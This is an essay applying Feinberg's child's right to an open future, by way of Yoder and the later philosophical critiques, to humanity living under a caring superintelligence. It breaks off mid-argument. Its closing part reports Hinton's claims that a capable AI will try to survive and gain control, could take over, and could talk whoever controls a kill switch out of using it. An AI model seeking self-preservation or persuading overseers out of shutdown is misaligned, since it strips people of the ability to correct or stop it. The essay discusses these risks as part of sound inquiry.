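# The Child's Right to an Open Future, Applied to Humanity under Superintelligent Care

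## What is the child's right to an open future?

The child's right to an open future is a moral right that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in a 1980 essay of the same name. Under this right, nobody may close off the important choices of adult life before the child can make them. Writers on ethics and law have since applied it to schooling, religion, medicine and genetics.

Feinberg gives the example of a two-month-old infant who cannot walk but, in his view, already has the right to walk down a public sidewalk. Anyone who cut off the infant's legs would violate that right immediately, long before the child could have used it. The bioethicist Dena Davis, quoted in Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, made the same point about reproduction. A young child cannot have children but will have a right to as an adult, so someone who sterilised the child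 would take that right away in advance. In both examples, part of the wrong is done to the adult the child will become, who will lack an option that adults ordinarily have. Children cannot defend their own future interests, as Darby (2013) notes in restating the example of the legs, so somebody else has to do it for them.

### Rights in trust

Feinberg sorted moral rights by who holds them. Adults and children share what he called A-C rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only autonomous adults hold A rights, such as the rights to vote, drink, choose a religion and stay out all night. The law makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most jurisdictions do not let children vote, marry, buy alcohol or take paid work.

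Feinberg divided C rights, which belong mainly to children, into dependency rights and rights in trust. Dependency rights are claims to food, clothing, shelter, care and protection, which children have because they cannot provide these things for themselves. Rights in trust resemble the autonomy rights of adults, but the child cannot exercise them yet. Others have to save them until the child grows up, and can violate them in the meantime. Each adult autonomy right has a counterpart among the rights in trust. For instance, because adults may choose their religion, a child has a claim that no one make that choice impossible beforehand. Feinberg called the rights in trust, taken together, "the right to an open future."

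A guardian can satisfy every dependency right and still violate a right in trust. A hungry child has a complaint now and usually voices it, but a child whose guardian has closed off most adult careers may be healthy, comfortable, fond of the guardian and unaware of any loss. The loss takes effect at twenty or thirty, when it may be too late to reverse. A guardian's kindness and a ward's contentment are therefore weak evidence that the guardian has respected the ward's future.

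The right is appealing partly because it seems to spare guardians from having to know which life is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes writers in Feinberg's tradition as taking a "meta-level" view, on which parents owe the child an adulthood in which he or she can choose a conception of the good. In practice, this means waiting, and *Is selecting better than modifying?* reports, in a discussion of gene editing in embryos, that Feinberg thought irreversible decisions should stay open until the child is mature and legally able to make them.

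Waiting works well for surgery that a child does not need, but less well for upbringing, because the years pass whatever the guardian does. A fourteen-year-old will spend the next two years either in a classroom or somewhere else, and both choices affect the child's future.

### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

That was the situation in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court case that became the standard test of the right. Wisconsin required children to attend school until the age of sixteen. Three fathers in Green County refused to send theirs after the eighth grade: Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, who were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, of the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. The children were Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed a compromise modeled on Pennsylvania's system, in which Amish teenagers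 attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, otherwise did farm and household work, and kept a journal of that work. The state superintendent rejected the proposal because it was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. The county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions, and the state took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

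The Amish accepted the first eight grades because their children needed to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because they believed it taught competition, worldly success and intellectual distinction, and took adolescents out of the community in the years when they should be learning to enjoy manual work and preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would harm the children psychologically and eventually destroy the Old Order community as it existed in the United States.

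Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices who took part, ruled for the parents. He accepted that the state has a strong interest in education, but held that only "interests of the highest order" that are not otherwise served can outweigh a legitimate claim to religious freedom. The claim had to be religious, and Burger wrote that Thoreau's reasons for withdrawing to Walden Pond would not have qualified. Wisconsin had argued that democracy needs educated citizens and that adults must be able to support themselves. Burger agreed, but found that one or two more years of school would do little for either goal. The Amish had prospered as a self-sufficient community in America for more than two hundred years, and those in Green County were not known to have committed crimes or drawn public assistance. Donald Erickson, an expert on education, called their learning by doing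 an "ideal" preparation for adult life in the Amish community.

A defender of an open future would worry about an ideal preparation for Amish life, and Wisconsin did argue that some of these children would leave the community ill-equipped for life outside it. Burger called this highly speculative. He saw no specific evidence that the Amish lost members, and no reason to think that hard-working people with practical skills would fail outside. He said the argument that parents might deprive their children of an intelligent choice between the Amish world and the one around it would apply equally to any church school short of college. He added that a state that forced two more years of high school on these children would itself "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child."

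This last reply is better than the others, because the state may close off options as well as the parents. If the Amish were right about adolescence, two years of high school would keep a child from growing into a person at home in that community. But the reply shows only that both courses involve losses, and it leaves open whether the losses are equal. The evidence on how many children leave was against Burger. Justice Byron White, who voted with him, read the record as showing that many children desert the faith when they come of age. Justice William O. Douglas cited Hostetler's own finding of a 30 per cent defection rate in one Pennsylvania church, and reports by others of rates up to 50 per cent. If a third of a congregation's children may leave it, planning for their lives outside it is hardly speculation.

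White's concurrence, which Justices William Brennan and Potter Stewart joined, comes closer to the idea that Feinberg would later develop. White wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians, and that a state may legitimately try to give them an option besides the life they grew up in. He found the question close but sided with the parents because the survival of the sect was at stake and the departure from the law was relatively slight. The children had already had eight years of school, and Wisconsin had not shown that those who stopped there would be unable to pick up academic skills later. White said "this would be a very different case for me" if the parents had refused all schooling.

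Douglas dissented in part. The majority had treated the dispute as one between parents and state because the parents faced prosecution, and it had decided the case on the parents' religious freedom. Douglas thought the decision imperilled the student's future, since a child who might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" would have to break with the Amish tradition to do it. He wanted the children to be asked for their own views. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school, so Douglas joined the judgment for her father. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy, so he would have sent their cases back for hearings. He thought this was practical because a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in the state.

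The hearing Douglas proposed protects something slightly different from an open future, though readers often take his opinion as a defense of one, understandably given its language. A hearing gives weight to what a fifteen-year-old wants now, while a right in trust belongs to the same person at thirty, and she can give it up at fifteen as effectively as a parent can. Frieda Yoder's sincere testimony settled the matter for Douglas, but it could not have been enough by itself for Feinberg, because on his account a trustee sometimes has to protect a child's future from the child.

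### Why Feinberg accepted the result

Feinberg still agreed with the Court's decision. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports that he sided with White on the narrow ground that the difference between eight and ten years of school is minor for the child's interests but possibly crucial for the survival of the Amish. But in the same essay, Feinberg warned that educating a child for only one way of life irrevocably closes the others. A boy educated this way may become a pious Amish farmer, but he will struggle to become an engineer, a physician or a research scientist. Feinberg wanted schooling to send young people into the world "with as many open opportunities as possible" (quoted in Millum).

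Bandman finds it puzzling, even inconsistent, that Feinberg wants children to have as many opportunities as possible yet approves of taking away two years of school. The positions are compatible if the right is one strong consideration among several, so that a small loss to the child can give way to a very large loss to others. Feinberg seems to have understood it that way. But this defense works only if the child's loss really is small, and Bandman rightly asks how many pupils who leave after the eighth grade ever come back for the eleventh and twelfth, which colleges normally require. White gives no figure in his opinion and writes only that the state had failed to prove the harm. If hardly any do come back, pupils who miss the ninth and tenth grades usually also lose the later grades and the chance of college, so the harm is much greater than the loss of two years of school. Feinberg's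 principle may well be sound and his estimate in this case too generous to the parents.

Bandman also thinks an open future is the wrong thing to ask for. He treats it as a liberty right, a right to be left alone, and imagines a boy called Henry whose parents let him roam the streets as soon as he can run. Henry is free, but he may grow up to be a skilled pickpocket. Bandman argues that children instead have a right to develop, which includes care, nurture and enlightenment as well as freedom. The example is a fair warning against equating openness with neglect. It is less convincing as a criticism of Feinberg, who already asks adults, in his remarks on education, to equip the child with knowledge and skills, which they can't do by leaving the child alone.

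### Self-determination and self-fulfilment

Feinberg based the right on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment. Self-determination matters because adults are entitled to run their own lives, and they have little left to decide if a parent settled the main questions twenty years earlier. Self-fulfilment matters because a life goes better when it gives scope to a person's own talents and inclinations, and someone who starts out with many options has a better chance of finding one that fits. Feinberg drew on both values in saying that schooling should help the child choose the life that "best fits his native endowment and matured disposition".

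For ordinary parents and children, the two values mostly support the same conduct, because parents are poor judges of what will suit a toddler at the age of forty. Keeping the child's options open respects the later adult's choice and also protects against the parents' mistakes.

The aims of fulfilment and self-determination conflict once someone can judge well what kind of life would suit a child. A five-year-old girl with a rare gift for the violin might find the life that suits her best by practising six hours a day at the expense of almost everything else, and she might later be grateful for it. But at eighteen she would have only one thing she could do well. A parent who cared only about her fulfilment would start the lessons, while one who cared only about her self-determination would hold back, at the risk that she would use her wider choice of careers to pick one that wastes her talent.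 In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg put self-determination first for adults, arguing that competent people may make choices about their own lives that are bad for them, and that others may not overrule them for their own good. Children are a harder case, partly because upbringing helps form the dispositions that a fitting life is supposed to fit, a puzzle that Feinberg himself raised.

How much weight self-fulfilment and self-determination each carry therefore depends on how much the guardian knows. If a guardian could tell, almost without error, which life would fulfil a particular child, keeping other options open as insurance against a mistake would be worth very little. The argument from self-fulfilment would begin to favour steering the child into that life and letting the alternatives lapse, and only self-determination would still count firmly against it. This extends Feinberg's argument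 beyond what he claimed, since he was writing about parents, schools and courts, which never have such knowledge. But it is where a far more capable guardian would most challenge the right. Anyone who values open futures only because they tend to produce happier adults would have little reason to object to a guardian that can produce happier adults without them.

### From schools to genes

Davis did more than anyone to apply Feinberg's idea to genetics. Genetic counsellors had traditionally stayed neutral, giving clients information and leaving decisions to them. *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Davis, 1997) examines three kinds of request that made this neutrality uncomfortable. Some parents with an inherited disability, such as deafness or dwarfism, wanted help having a child who shared it. Other parents wanted to test a healthy child for a disorder that appears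 only in adulthood, and others wanted to choose their child's sex.

The usual approach to such requests is to weigh the parents' autonomy against the child's welfare. This is difficult with deafness, because many deaf people deny that a deaf child is worse off. Davis proposed weighing the parents' autonomy against the child's own future autonomy instead, and described the counsellors' predicament in the same terms in a shorter article of the same year and title. As *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* summarises the argument, the objection to deliberately having a deaf child is then that the parents have closed off options, including full participation in hearing culture. This objection doesn't depend on showing that deaf lives go badly. As in *Yoder*, a minority community values its way of life, parents want their children to belong to it, and a child might one day have wanted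 something else. Davis saw the connection and, in another essay of 1997, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, used the Amish case to think about subjects that seem far removed from it. Her later book, *Genetic Dilemmas* (2010), argues more generally that respect for the future autonomy of children whom reproductive technology helps to create should limit what their parents may choose.

Some parents have made such choices. Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, used a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. Their story was reported worldwide, and in *Selecting for Disability* Dorfman credits it with inspiring a 2008 amendment to British law that restricts such selection by parents using in-vitro fertilisation.

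The extension changes the reach of the right considerably. Amish parents shape an existing child who can object at fifteen, whereas parents who select an embryo settle part of the child's genetic makeup before there is anyone to consult, and later schooling cannot undo it. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* observes that appeals to an open future have since become common in arguments about cloning and genetic engineering, though how such techniques would threaten the right remains in dispute. Millum notes that the right is also invoked in debates about cochlear implants and vaccinating children against smoking. Most of these writers assume that Feinberg proved the right exists, but Millum denies that he did.

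### Superintelligent care

Like children, humans might one day live under a guardian that knows far more than they do. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in every field. None exists yet. Superintelligent care is an arrangement in which a well-meaning superintelligence holds decisive power over human affairs and uses it for people's good. Assuming that it means well sets aside the more familiar fear of a hostile or indifferent machine and isolates a problem that would remain if that fear proved groundless. People under such care might have food, medicine, safety and company, everything that a dependency right covers for a child, and their descendants might still discover that they could no longer change their form of government, take up work that mattered, or manage without the superintelligence. No published work appears to apply Feinberg's argument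 to this situation in full, so much of the answer has to be reconstruction. The question is whether a superintelligence that cared for humanity would owe it what Feinberg thought parents owe a child, a future with its important options still open, and what the superintelligence would have to do, and refrain from doing, to keep them open.

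## Does the right exist, and how open must a future be?

Feinberg's idea can serve as a model for what a superintelligence would owe humanity only if parents owe their children an open future. Millum (2014) denies that Feinberg's essay proves this. In his view, the right is far too demanding of parents if taken literally, and once writers soften it into something sensible, it no longer gives any guidance.

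### Capacities, skills, options and preferences

Millum separates four things that an upbringing can change. Capacities are the general powers a person needs to run a life, above all the ability to reason about what to do in light of their own values. They develop with ordinary care, and neglect can stunt them. Skills, such as speaking a language, reading, playing music and bowling, are narrower, and some are very hard to learn after childhood. Options are the courses of action available to someone, which depend on their capacities, their skills and outside circumstances such as money. Preferences, which for him include values, guide a person's choices and range from tastes in food to religious convictions.

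A person can have some of these without the others. A woman of thirty may be able to decide whether she wants to be a doctor and still have no chance of becoming one, because she never learned any chemistry or cannot pay for medical school. Or she may know chemistry and have the money but have grown up believing that medicine is sinful.

How much the right covers depends on how one reads it. On the strong reading, guardians must protect, as far as feasible, every option the future adult might permissibly choose. On the moderate reading, they must protect a reasonable range of skills and options, perhaps the especially important ones. The weak reading covers only the development of capacities. On any reading, the right may be negative, positive or both. A negative right forbids certain treatment, such as marrying off a young child, and usually holds against everyone. A positive right requires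 someone, normally the parents or the state, to provide something, such as schooling.

Feinberg's wording supports both a strong and a moderate reading. His call for "as many open opportunities as possible" suggests the strong one, but he also described the wrong as closing off "certain key options", which sounds moderate. Later writers have mostly taken the moderate view. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, whom Millum quotes, ask parents to leave a child with a range of possible life plans, the skills to pursue a reasonable number of them, and the ability to deliberate about which to choose.

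Hardly any philosopher rejects the weak reading, so it settles few arguments, although people may underestimate its implications. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, in a critique of the *Yoder* decision, defend at length a child's claim to an education in critical reflection, and a school-leaving age of fourteen might fall short of even that. But most disputes about upbringing concern skills, options and values, which the weak reading does not address.

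Millum thinks Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, whatever Feinberg preferred. The method starts from a right that adults have, such as the right to choose an occupation, and lists the actions that this right protects. It then works backwards to the capacities, skills and options a person would need for each action. Guardians must preserve any of these that a childhood could destroy. People disagree bitterly about how to raise children but largely agree that adults may choose their own religion, job and spouse, so the method is attractive because it promises to settle the dispute from a point of agreement. But it does not distinguish options like medicine from options like bowling. Anyone who wants to protect only options like medicine needs a further view about which options matter, and Feinberg does not supply one.

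### Feinberg's two arguments

One argument for the right draws an analogy with an infant whose legs someone cuts off. Millum thinks the analogy misleads in two ways. First, the infant already has a right not to be mutilated, and amputating the legs of a child who would never have walked would still be a terrible wrong, so our horror at the example may have little to do with the future. Second, the infant loses the capacity to walk, whereas a child who leaves school early loses some careers out of many. Millum compares the child's claim to the right to own property, which even competent adults who own nothing have. That right protects what people legitimately acquire, but does not entitle them to any particular house or field. Likewise, a child's claim to grow up able to choose a career would not by itself be a claim to any particular set of careers.

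The second objection is stronger than the first. Mutilation is certainly wrong apart from its effects on the future, but those effects seem to make it worse. Sterilising a healthy girl is surely worse than performing the same operation on a girl who could never have had children, because the healthy girl would have been able to have them as an adult. So the analogy supports a right in trust, but only over capacities, which is the weak reading.

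Feinberg also hints at a more formal argument, from the value of autonomy. Millum's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy rights protect certain choices.
2. When a right protects someone's choice, nobody else may make that choice without a very strong justification.
3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have autonomy rights.
4. So when they are adults, nobody else may make their protected choices for them without a very strong justification.
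5. So nobody may make those choices for them now without a very strong justification.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. Step 4 holds because we have to respect what autonomous people decide, but a two-year-old is not autonomous and has decided nothing. Her future autonomy does not change this, because what counts is the decision a person makes now. In Millum's example, Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but today he says yes. Bailu may take the pen, regardless of what Amitabh said yesterday or would say tomorrow.

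One could reply that Bailu may not take Amitabh's pen while he is asleep, even though a sleeping man is not deciding anything. But Amitabh owned the pen and could make decisions about it before he fell asleep, and the child has never been in that position. Millum concedes in a note that respect for people who are not yet autonomous may work differently from respect for people whose autonomy persists over time. He adds that this is the point in dispute, so a defender cannot assume it. His objection therefore leaves a gap in the argument but does not show that the conclusion is false. Filling that gap would require a principle like "it is wrong to do something now that will leave a person unable to make a protected choice once she is ready." This is plausible, at least for big choices, but it is very nearly the right to an open future itself, so it needs its own defence and does not follow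 from the rights of adults.

### The refused baptism and the change of school

Millum thinks the strong reading would have absurd results even if the argument worked. Adults may express their political views by talking to their neighbours, publishing a newspaper or broadcasting on television. If the right were a positive one, children would be entitled to reach adulthood with the means to do all of this, and parents or taxpayers would have to give each of them a fortune.

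A purely negative right avoids that burden, because parents then only have to refrain from closing options. Millum offers two cases against this version. In one, a popular local sect admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home, free, with no duty to attend anything afterwards. Graeme refuses, so his daughter can never join. In the other, Shamina takes an enticing job in a different city and moves her son to a new school. Both schools are adequate, but the new one has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language, so her son's musical talent will go undeveloped and he will find the dropped language much harder to learn later.

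Both parents have closed an option permanently, or nearly so, yet neither seems to have violated a child's rights. The baptism case is awkward for Feinberg because religion is central to what adult autonomy protects. It would be more awkward if a second sect admitted only people whom no other church had baptised, because then Graeme could not keep both options open whatever he did.

A defender might answer that the right is only one consideration among several, as Feinberg seems to have thought about the Amish, and that Shamina's career outweighs a few music lessons. But the argument from autonomy forbids making a protected choice for someone without a *very strong* justification, and an enticing job is only an ordinary reason. If ordinary reasons are enough, the right is much weaker than the argument implies. The defender could instead insist that Graeme and Shamina do act wrongly. Millum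 admits that people have been badly mistaken about parental authority before, as when many in the West believed for centuries that the male head of a household should have almost absolute power over his children. But he sees no reason to accept such an unwelcome conclusion when the argument for the strong reading has already failed.

Arneson and Shapiro found further problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on children's rights. There may be no definite number of options to maximise, and some good lives, such as a musician's, are available only to people who gave up others early. The entry also gives the example of a child who is not taught every instrument in the orchestra. She cannot become a soloist on the ones she missed, but it is unclear whether this harms her. Past some point, an extra option seems to have no value.

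### Can an upbringing leave a future open?

The philosopher Claudia Mills went further in 2003 and doubted that openness was the right aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, she says parents can try to give the child a maximally open future, direct the child towards a future they value, or compromise. But they cannot avoid steering, because encouraging a child towards one life closes down others.

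The claim that steering is unavoidable does not by itself weaken Feinberg's argument much. William Galston, a political theorist who defends parents' right to choose religious schools, similarly argued that families cannot help shaping children in specific ways. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, replies that Feinberg never denied this. Feinberg expected parents to make every reasonable effort to pass on their values by example and precept, and objected only when their influence left the grown child unable to choose differently. On this view, a Catholic upbringing is compatible with an open future as long as the adult can leave the Church.

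Mills's claim about perspective is more troublesome. An outsider sees that medicine, science and technology are closed to an Amish child. Her parents see farming, blacksmithing and woodworking, and think she has plenty to choose from. The outsider may answer that high school would only add to her options, since she could still become a farmer afterwards. But if she would lose her place in the community by going, as the Amish argued in *Yoder*, then each upbringing offers something the other doesn't. Deciding which one leaves her future more open requires judging how much the options are worth, and the right seemed to make that sort of judgment unnecessary.

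Mills proposes describing options as encouraged or discouraged, fostered or inhibited, rather than open or closed. This is a more accurate description of most of what parents do. A father who sneers at ballet makes it harder for his son to become a dancer, but not impossible. Some options do close completely, though. Graeme's daughter will never belong to that sect, however much anyone encourages her. A guardian needs both sets of terms because people can often overcome discouragement later, but not an impossibility.

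She also thinks that Feinberg values the child's future at the expense of the present. A ten-year-old who spends every afternoon on a different activity, so as to rule nothing out, may be having a poor childhood. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children*, which is mainly about consent to medical treatment, compares an open-future childhood to waiting in a long corridor lined with doors and never entering a room that might close off the others. It accepts that some doors are best avoided, such as those that lead to self-harm, but contrasts this childhood with that of a child who engages deeply in a single worthwhile activity. Ten years with one instrument or one faith can give a child something that three months with each of forty cannot. Depth may even help with choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals hold that autonomous people need a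 firm character, and that growing up within a particular way of life is the easiest way to develop one.

These points are very damaging to a duty to maximise options, but they leave room for a more modest duty. Mianna Lotz defended one in her reply to Mills, *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2006). In the passage that Millum quotes, she says that parents must help to ensure that the child has "a range of feasible and valuable options", and must try to develop the child's skills of finding information, reflecting critically and deliberating independently. Because the options must be valuable, her account avoids Mills's objection that some options are base or worthless and no parent need keep them open. The duty to develop these skills also suits parents with strong convictions, since they may recommend their own way of life as long as they equip the child to assess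 it. Lotz argues, for example, that atheist parents should not stop their child from going to a church meeting if the child wants to go.

Millum is not persuaded that the right explains this. The child wants to go to church *now*, and respect for the present wishes of a child who can partly think for herself is reason enough to let her. He also notes that Lotz accepts Feinberg's argument for the right but does not use his method to work out what parents must do. She relies instead on Joseph Raz and Tamar Schapiro, who write about helping others become capable of autonomous action. Millum takes this as a sign that the right adds nothing to the argument, but it could equally be a sign that Lotz found a better foundation for the right than Feinberg had. If parents ought to provide valuable options and good judgment, the failure of Feinberg's argument does not remove that duty.

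### Enough options, or a right to develop

Lotz asks for a range but does not say how wide it must be. David Archard had already proposed a "satisficing" interpretation of an open future in 2002, under which the range need only be wide enough. Economists use the word for settling on a good enough option when the best is unattainable or not worth the search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise holds that a child should have enough autonomy to make reasonable life choices, which requires both an ability to think and act independently and a set of feasible and valuable options. The entry grants that no sharp line marks when a child has enough, but holds that we can still have a good sense of what is adequate.

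This deals easily with the hard cases. Graeme's daughter can join another religion or none, and Shamina's son will still have a decent education, so neither child falls below the threshold. But "enough" can't just be a number of options. A boy who may become a dairy farmer, a pig farmer, a beekeeper or any of thirty other things on the same land has more options than a boy who may become a farmer, a nurse, a soldier or a priest, yet the second boy plainly has the more open future. So setting a threshold requires a view about how options differ, as well as how many a person needs. A threshold also doesn't settle whether a guardian may close further options for no good reason once the ward has enough.

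Bandman bases his rival right to develop on the legal theorist D.N. MacCormick's distinction between will-based rights, which protect a person's choices, and interest-based rights, which protect benefits that people need whether or not they can choose for themselves. He considers the right to an open future essentially will-based and the right to develop interest-based. One of his cases is Martin, a fourteen-year-old with a cleft palate and harelip, whose father believed in mental healing and refused surgery. Bandman holds that Martin's interest in growing up without the deformity overrides the father's right to decide, even though Martin agreed with his father. He would also give those who look after children less discretion than a trustee has, so that they protect what belongs to the child much as a night watchman protects other people's property.

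In Martin's case, a defender of an open future would reach the same verdict, since the untreated jaw will limit him as an adult and he is too young to give up the options he would lose. The right to develop does have an advantage for younger children, because it covers care and learning that benefit them immediately, which partly answers Mills's complaint about the neglected present. But it faces the same difficulty in settling how much development a child is owed. Bandman says that parents may not prevent children from developing "to the optimal limits of their capacities", but no child can do that in every direction. A girl who reaches her limit on the violin will probably not reach it in physics. John Eekelaar's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is a more modest right to develop one's potential so as to enter adulthood without disadvantage, though someone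 still has to decide which disadvantages count.

### Does the right add anything?

The criticisms so far could help improve the right, but Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that we should give it up. He finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind, negative or positive. He says that any sound conclusions people draw from it could be drawn instead from the child's interests or from other, undisputed rights, and that talk of an open future only hides the considerations that matter. His examples are genetic testing for adult-onset disorders and selection for disability, two issues to which Davis had applied the right. Garrett, Lantos and Biesecker take a similar view of testing in *Rethinking the "open future" argument*, which recommends using a broader model of children's interests to decide when to test.

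Genetic testing is a good example for the critics. Suppose a ten-year-old may have inherited a disease that appears at forty. The usual argument for waiting is that a test now would take away her choice, as an adult, not to know. But waiting also takes away her chance to grow up knowing, with time to adjust and plan. The aim of keeping her future open doesn't settle which loss is worse, so the doctor has to consider her interests, including whether the knowledge would frighten or help her and whether anything useful could be done with it before she is eighteen.

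Whether interests can replace the right altogether depends on what they include. Suppose a girl can claim a second citizenship, but only if her guardian files a form before she turns ten. The guardian correctly predicts that she would emigrate at twenty-five and be slightly less happy abroad, so the guardian lets the deadline pass. Nobody has touched her body or damaged her capacity to reason, and her life will go a little better. If she has a complaint when she finds out, her welfare cannot explain it. Millum could say that people also have an interest in settling such matters for themselves, but then he has kept most of what Feinberg wanted to protect and rejected the name. Or he could say that she has no complaint, which is consistent but which many people would find hard to accept. The difference would matter in practice only for a guardian that could predict happiness this well, as a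 superintelligence might.

Specialists still dispute whether children have a positive right to an open future and what such a right would contain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on parenthood, which Millum co-wrote.

A moderate reading seems to survive these objections, though without Feinberg's proof. Millum himself sketches the best argument for it. A right to own property is of little use to someone who will never have any, and the capacity to choose is worth developing because there will be worthwhile things to choose among. Anyone who owes a child that capacity therefore also owes the child a decent set of options. Millum accepts that this leads to a sensible position, but points out that it reverses Feinberg's reasoning, because we must know which options people are entitled to before we can say what the right protects.

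His two cases suggest where such an account might begin. Graeme's daughter loses the option of one sect but can still choose her religion, and Shamina's son loses a language and some music but can still choose his work. By contrast, a girl whose parents bound her to a husband in infancy cannot choose whom to marry, and a boy whose education fits him only for the family farm loses most of his choice of work. It therefore seems reasonable to protect a real choice within each important part of life, such as faith, work, marriage and where to live, and to let guardians close particular options within those parts for ordinary reasons. This is a reconstruction, and it still needs an argument about which parts of life are important and how much variety makes a choice real. That argument has to come from a view of what people need to live well and by their own decisions, rather than from the rights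 of adults, which protect trivial choices along with serious ones.

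## Does the duty carry over from one child to all of humanity?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, is the best-known person to cast a superintelligence as a parent. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he urged technology companies to give AI systems "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that a capable AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, so developers should make it care about people instead of trying to dominate it. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother.

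He gave a fuller version to the interviewer Hejuan Zhao, which Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their babies crying, rewarded them with hormones for being kind, and made them genuinely care. Hinton wants developers to build a superintelligence that cares more about people than about itself. It could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but he thinks it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off. He kept returning to the idea in 2026, including at a spring conference in Toronto and in the Vienna Gödel Lecture, which TU Wien Informatics (2026) hosted in October.

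A baby can get its mother to feed, change and pick it up by crying, but it has no say in which town the family lives in or what language it will grow up speaking. Hinton accepts that a superintelligence would have power over people similar to a mother's power over her baby. He told Zhao that a much smarter system will be able to take over if it wants to, so the task is to make it not want to. He also dismissed kill switches, because the system could persuade whoever controlled the switch not to use it. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Under this arrangement, people would get the care they demanded, and the superintelligence would be able to decide everything else.

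In the reported versions of Hinton's proposal, humanity remains a child permanently. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* quotes one of his slides in Toronto, which said that an AI with maternal instincts would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Happiness and realised potential are close to what Feinberg called self-fulfilment, but the slide included nothing like self-determination. In the Zhao interview, Hinton also compared humanity to a disabled child who will never be as clever as its mother but whose mother still wants it to do as well as it can. The comparison is kind, but it leaves humanity under a guardian's care for life. But Hinton was trying to explain how people might survive, and he told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months.

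An early attempt to build this kind of care has the same gap. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulates a world where people become thirsty and ask an AI agent for water. The agent earns rewards for its own task but must serve each request within two steps. A learned measure scores every available action from 0 to 1 by how well it protects the person who asked, and a veto normally rules out any action that scores below one half. In an experiment that combined this task with one about speech, protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But in the water world, Balogh counts only two harms, missing a deadline and giving someone poisoned water. An agent that brought people clean water on time all their lives, but left them unable to fetch any themselves, would be counted as causing no harm. That omission is reasonable in a first experiment,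 but it suggests that developers will find it easier to specify what a dependency right covers than what a right in trust covers.

The comparison between a superintelligence and a parent can also focus on growing up. A superintelligent parent would then protect people from catastrophe but let them make smaller mistakes. It would respect values that differed from its own, withdraw support as people became more competent, and leave more decisions to them as their civilisation matured. This is much closer to Feinberg than Hinton's version, in which the mother succeeds as long as the baby thrives, because the parent's success depends on what people can eventually do on their own.

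### How old is humanity?

Several years earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had compared humanity to an adolescent, without proposing a parent. Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humanity is about 200,000 years old. Its strength and its ability to get into trouble are both growing quickly. Societies protect adolescents from dangers they do not yet understand and grant them adult freedoms gradually. Ord writes that humanity lacks "the luxury of a caring guardian" and will have to grow up fast. Under the care of a superintelligence, humanity would have such a guardian.

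The comparison is less informative about what such a guardian might do than it first appears. If humanity lasts a million years, it has lived about a fifth of its life, which corresponds to age sixteen in a life of eighty years. But Ord, in *The Precipice*, also points out that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which places present-day humanity in its "earliest infancy". If humanity lasts five hundred million years, it is less than two weeks old on the same scale. Parents may properly decide almost everything for a baby of that age and far less for a sixteen-year-old, so the guardian's authority would depend heavily on how long we assume humanity will last, which has nothing to do with anyone's competence.

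Ord's better evidence for humanity's immaturity is how it behaves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that it lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid disastrous mistakes. That may well be true of humanity as a whole without being true of the people in it. A parliament of sensible adults can fail to pass a budget, and that wouldn't justify appointing guardians to choose the members' jobs and spouses. If humanity's failures are failures of coordination, they support help with coordination, and perhaps a veto over engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but not a general guardianship over people's lives.

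### The argument in steps

Neither Hinton nor Ord uses Feinberg's right. A reconstruction of the argument that would extend it from children to humanity might run as follows:

1. Anyone with power over choices that someone else will later be entitled to make holds those choices in trust, and must not close off the important ones without a very strong reason.
2. A caring superintelligence would have such power over humanity.
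3. There is someone who will later be entitled to make those choices, and whom the superintelligence could pre-empt.
4. So the superintelligence owes that person or group an open future.

The conclusion also needs a premise that is easy to overlook, which is that a machine can owe anybody anything.

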